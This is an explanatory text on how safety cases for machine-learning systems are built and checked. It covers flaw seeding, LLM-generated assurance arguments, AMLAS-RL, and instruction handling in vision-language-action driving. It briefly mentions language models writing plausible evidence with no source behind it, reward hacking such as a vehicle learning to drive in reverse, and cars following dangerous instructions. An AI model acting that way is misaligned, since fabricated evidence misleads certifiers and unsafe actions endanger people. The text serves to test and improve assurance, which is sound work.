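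A developer could measure how well a review team finds flaws by planting some in a copy of the safety case. Suppose a colleague plants 20 flaws, and the reviewers find 14 of them along with seven real ones. If real flaws are as hard to find as planted ones, the reviewers found about 70% of the real flaws, so the case had about ten and about three remain. The estimate is rough with such small numbers, and it will be too optimistic if the planted flaws are easier to find than the real ones. For example, most reviewers would notice a limit that changes from 1% to 3% between two documents sooner than a weather condition that nobody thought to list.

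## Filling patterns automatically and adapting them to newer models

A 500-page safety case takes a long time to write and review. Yu and colleagues found that language models can assist reviewers, and researchers are also building tools that fill in argument patterns. The US Federal Aviation Administration's roadmap for AI safety suggests that software could generate certification documents. Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, cite this suggestion as part of the "buzz" that made them look for the science behind it.

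Some tools, called model-based, fill patterns by copying entries from design models and analysis results. For a pattern containing the claim "model M satisfies requirement R", an engineer writes a mapping that specifies where a program finds each entry: M in the system's architecture model, each R in the requirements database, and the evidence in the test records. The program then writes one claim for each requirement in the database. The copying is exact, so any mistakes come from the mapping or the database. If nobody entered a requirement for fog, the argument has no claim about fog, and the program reports no error.

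Such tools need arguments in a form that software can process. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) uses the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel, a standard that supports both GSN and CAE, and displays the results in GSN.

Other tools give a language model the pattern and a system description as text, then ask it to write the argument. This works with scattered documents that no mapping covers, but the model can also write a plausible entry for which no document exists.

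### A complete argument with little evidence

In *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*, Odu, Belle and Wang filled in AMLAS patterns by hand and then asked GPT-4o to recreate the result. Baidu Apollo is an open-source driving system, and the safety case covers its component that predicts where nearby vehicles and pedestrians will move. They gave GPT-4o the patterns, converted into structured text, and one worked example, an argument about a DeepMind system.

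The handmade version was the reference answer for GPT-4o, so its quality matters. It has 38 GSN elements, including 15 goals and five solutions. It uses only the AMLAS stages for scoping, requirements and deployment, following an earlier method for systems already in operation. It leaves out the data, learning and verification stages, which supply six of the ten artefacts used directly as evidence in the 2025 version of AMLAS.

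One requirement limits the average distance between predicted and actual positions to 0.001 metres. A car at 50 km/h travels that far in 72 microseconds, and the sensors that measure the actual position are typically accurate only to centimetres. Nobody could predict a pedestrian's path so precisely. Odu and colleagues report no measured error to compare with the limit.

The deployment stage has a similar gap. The team assumed that the component showed no erroneous behaviour, so it left the erroneous behaviour log out of the argument. It describes the integration test results as showing satisfactory safety but gives no numbers. It also had no access to the driving and simulation data needed to analyse the effects of later changes.

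Two of the co-authors then rated the case on nine criteria, such as clarity, vagueness and correct use of GSN elements, giving an average of 1.28 on a scale where 1 is best. One criterion covers defeaters and counter-evidence, but none covers whether anyone has carried out the tests. A language model that matched this case perfectly would reproduce the one-millimetre requirement and the assumption of no errors, and would get full marks for accuracy.

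The links between claims need checking as well as the wording. One collection of cases written by GPT-4o contained only the text of the elements, so *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) used the same model to add the links afterwards. The resulting diagrams look the same as ones an engineer drew after working out the reasoning.

### What a link to a document is worth

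*An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built for Catalink, a small company that makes a wildfire monitoring system. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires Catalink to show that the system is secure. The tool uses a language model that searches the company's documents before it writes the assurance case.

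The tool starts with one legal requirement and a short product description. It searches the company's design documents, test reports and audit records, refines its searches based on what it finds, and writes a tree of claims, arguments and evidence. It produced 70 assurance cases for seven requirements, with 356 items of evidence, of which 307 (86%) refer to a source.

Ikhwantri and colleagues state that this percentage measures traceability, not whether the evidence is correct. The 307 references lead to only 42 different sources, so each source supports about seven items on average. A reference can also lead to an irrelevant document. For example, a claim about encryption counts as traceable even if it cites the password policy. They treat the 49 items without a reference as a useful sign of missing documentation, although the search may have missed a document.

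To check the links, they trained a second model to decide whether one statement supports another. On records from an independent auditor, it was right for 21 of 24 pairs of statements (88%). With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 97%. The product owner, who is also a co-author, reviewed a sample of predictions from the same version and considered only 42% of them technically correct, answering "no" or "unsure" for the rest.

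The training examples explain part of the difficulty, because the team made the unsupported pairs by matching evidence with unrelated claims. A model trained this way learns to recognise whether two statements are related, which is much easier than judging whether the evidence is enough to support the claim.

The wildfire system also uses machine learning to detect smoke and fire in camera images. The 70 cases concern cybersecurity, so they don't cover how many fires the system misses. A company could have a well-referenced case for the product and still have no evidence about its main safety function.

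### SafeDSE and claims that stay open

Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki (2026), in *SafeDSE*, use the model-based approach and are much stricter about what counts as evidence. Their tool designs computer systems in which software with different safety requirements shares processor cores. It chooses a safety architecture for each function, such as a "doer" that does the work and a "checker" that monitors it. It also decides which core runs each part and in what order.

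What the designer can claim depends on whether the doer and checker share a core. If they run on different cores, the checker can catch random hardware faults in the doer's core. If they share a core, a single fault can disable both, and the checker covers only systematic faults such as design errors. An argument pattern for doer/checker pairs cannot specify in advance which claim applies, because that depends on the finished design.

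SafeDSE produces the argument in three steps:

1. A solver searches for the cheapest design that meets the requirements on safety and speed.
2. A separate program, which shares no code with the solver's model, checks the design again and records each check. It calculates the timing by two different methods.
3. A generator writes a GSN argument that cites these records. It produces no argument at all if a lowest-level claim is unsupported and the tool has no stated reason for leaving it undeveloped.

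In the generated arguments, 49 to 62% of the lowest-level claims cite a check. An assignment of software to cores cannot establish the others. For example, SafeDSE does not calculate failure rates or the share of faults that a checker detects, and it cannot show that two teams wrote their software independently. An engineer has to support those claims by other means and also search for defeaters.

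These percentages are lower than the wildfire tool's 86%, but they represent better evidence. SafeDSE counts claims for which a program has verified a specific fact, while the wildfire tool counts items that mention a source. None of these percentages measures safety, and an author could raise any of them by deleting difficult claims.

SafeDSE does not deal with learnt models, and its checks, such as whether two parts run on the same core, have exact answers. A detector's miss rate, by contrast, is an estimate. The division between checked and open claims would still work well for the stop-sign detector.

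| Claim | What a program could check | What should stay undeveloped until someone supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The verification data are independent | No verification image is also in the development data | The developers have not seen the verification images |
| The training data are complete | Every viable combination of conditions has the required number of images | The required number is high enough |
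| The detector meets its requirement | The measured result is within the limit in the requirements document | The labels are correct and the test represents the road |
| The car uses the tested model | The two model files are identical | The model gives the same outputs on the car's hardware |

The third check would have caught the mismatched limits in the SMIRK case, but only if the program took the limit from the requirements document and not from the test report. The mapping should therefore take each limit from the document that sets it.

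A second scoring program is also less independent here than SafeDSE's separate checker, because both scoring programs would use the same labels.

### Reinforcement learning replaces data sets with plans

Better tools don't help if the pattern does not fit the model. AMLAS is designed mainly for models trained on labelled examples, but in reinforcement learning the model generates its own data by acting and observing what happens. The sepsis team showed that developers can still use AMLAS for reinforcement learning, but the team's model learned from a fixed set of patient records.

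In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapt the method and call the result AMLAS-RL. The largest change is in the data stage, where a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan replace the three data sets. The training plan covers the simulator, how each practice run starts and ends, and what the developers record. An independent team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers.

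The four data properties still apply, but to the simulator and the plans. The simulator is accurate if it reproduces the real physics, complete if it covers the operating environment, and relevant if the simulated inputs resemble those from the real sensors. For balance, the training plan has to encourage the model to explore and to revisit situations where necessary.

Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal, avoid an obstacle and spend little time in unsafe zones. Unlike many examples of AMLAS, it includes measured results. The verification team ran 500 trials with random starting positions and another 250 that started close to the obstacle. They also ran 5,000 trials to build a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle's behaviour. They analysed this model with a model checker, a program that calculates the probability of each outcome.

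| Requirement | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle | Model checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal with energy left in at least 60% of missions | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average | 17.5 on average |
| Hit the obstacle in at most 10% of missions | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle meets its requirements in general but fails the first two when it starts near the obstacle. They advise the developers to revise the three plans. This is a good use of targeted tests, because the vehicle would have passed on the random trials alone.

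Even the general result is weaker than it looks. With 500 trials, a success rate of 60.8% gives a 95% lower confidence bound of only about 57%. A vehicle that succeeds 58% of the time would score at least 60% in about one in five such tests. The figures for time in unsafe zones are averages, but the requirement limits the time in each mission. If three-quarters of missions spent five steps in unsafe zones and the rest spent 47, the average would be 15.5, even though a quarter of missions broke the limit.

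The formal part needs checking too. The published definitions make state 2 a collision and state 3 the goal, but the formulas for collisions and for reaching the goal swap the two numbers. Read literally, they require the vehicle to crash in at least 60% of missions. The reward formula also subtracts a negative cost, so a collision would earn the vehicle ten points. The results suggest that these are misprints and that the software is correct, but an assessor would have to look at the code to be sure.

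The deployment stage has no results because the vehicle did not pass verification. Imrie and colleagues describe what the team would do next, such as logging whole sequences of actions and looking for reward hacking, where a model earns a high reward through behaviour that nobody wanted. For example, the vehicle might learn to drive everywhere in reverse, which could damage its cargo. They plan to repeat the study with a physical robot.

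### Cars that take spoken or written instructions

A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes camera images and plain-language instructions and produces driving actions. SimLingo is one such model, and it can also generate text explanations of its driving. With a VLA model, unlike with a stop-sign detector, a passenger may tell the car to reverse while someone is standing behind it. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* addresses this hazard.

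The work offers one pattern for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions and another for arguing that it accepts safe ones. A developer needs both, because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first. The team extended an ordinary hazard analysis with "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car follows a safe instruction. They considered nine driving situations, including intersections, lane changes, overtaking and reversing.

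For SimLingo, the team supplied the hazard analysis, the system's functions and the operating context (the CARLA simulator), and used them to fill in the patterns. The goals are therefore specific, but the team describes no new tests of how often SimLingo follows a dangerous instruction or refuses a safe one.

Their algorithm makes it easy to overlook this. For each lowest-level goal, it looks for a suitable solution in the system's existing documents and attaches it. It has no step for running a new test or for handling a goal when the documents contain nothing suitable. A developer could add SafeDSE's rule and leave such a goal undeveloped, giving the reason "no rejection tests at intersections".

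By the 3/n rule, the missing tests would have to include about 300 independent tests without a failure to show that the car follows at most 1% of dangerous instructions in one situation, or about 2,700 for all nine situations. Ten ways of asking the car to reverse into the same pedestrian would not count as ten independent tests, because they share a scene. Someone also has to label each instruction as safe or dangerous in its context, as the team points out, since "turn left now" can be either.

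Passengers can also phrase requests in endless ways, so nobody can list them all as the stop-sign team could list 1,728 combinations of weather, light and damage. The team leaves ambiguous and deliberately misleading instructions to future work.

### Models that someone else trains and updates

Lee and colleagues cover a wider range of systems, including those built on large language models. They argue that developers discover much of what such a model can do only after training it, and that its behaviour depends on the prompts, documents and tools used with it. An organisation that uses another company's model also lacks much of the evidence that AMLAS requires.

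| AMLAS artefact | Stop-sign detector | Application built on another company's language model |
|---|---|---|
| Development data and log | The developers' own records | Often available only to the supplier |
| Verification data | Images with a right answer | Tasks on which experts may disagree |
| Model | A fixed file | A service that the supplier may change without notice |
| Description of the environment | Roads, weather and light | Also prompts, retrieved documents and connected tools |

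A review of 112 studies organised the elements of a safety case into three types of claim, five types of argument and seven families of evidence: empirical, mechanistic, comparative, expert-driven, formal, operational and model-based. The categories can overlap. For instance, a test that compares a new model with an old one is both empirical and comparative.

This helps a developer notice what kind of evidence is missing, but a category does not specify how much is enough. The review found the same weakness in earlier work, including comparisons with no explicit threshold and test results with no stated quality criteria. Lee and colleagues turned these findings into fields, constraints and update triggers in their templates. An empty threshold field is easier to notice than a threshold nobody mentioned, though the developer still has to choose the number and defend it.

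They also offer four patterns, which cover capabilities discovered through testing, comparisons without a known right answer, continual updates, and decisions based on thresholds. They illustrate the templates and one pattern with an AI system that evaluates tenders for a government.

For a system like this, a developer might claim that it makes no more mistakes than human evaluators. Suppose it agrees with a human panel on 96 of 100 tenders. The 95% upper bound on the disagreement rate is about 9%, but a disagreement is not necessarily the system's mistake. A second panel could judge the same tenders without seeing the first results. If the two panels disagree on ten of the 100, the system's four disagreements look unremarkable, unless all four involve small companies that it wrongly rejected. If the supplier updates the language model, the developer must repeat the comparison, preferably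 on tenders that were not in the model's training data and that the people adjusting its prompts have not seen.
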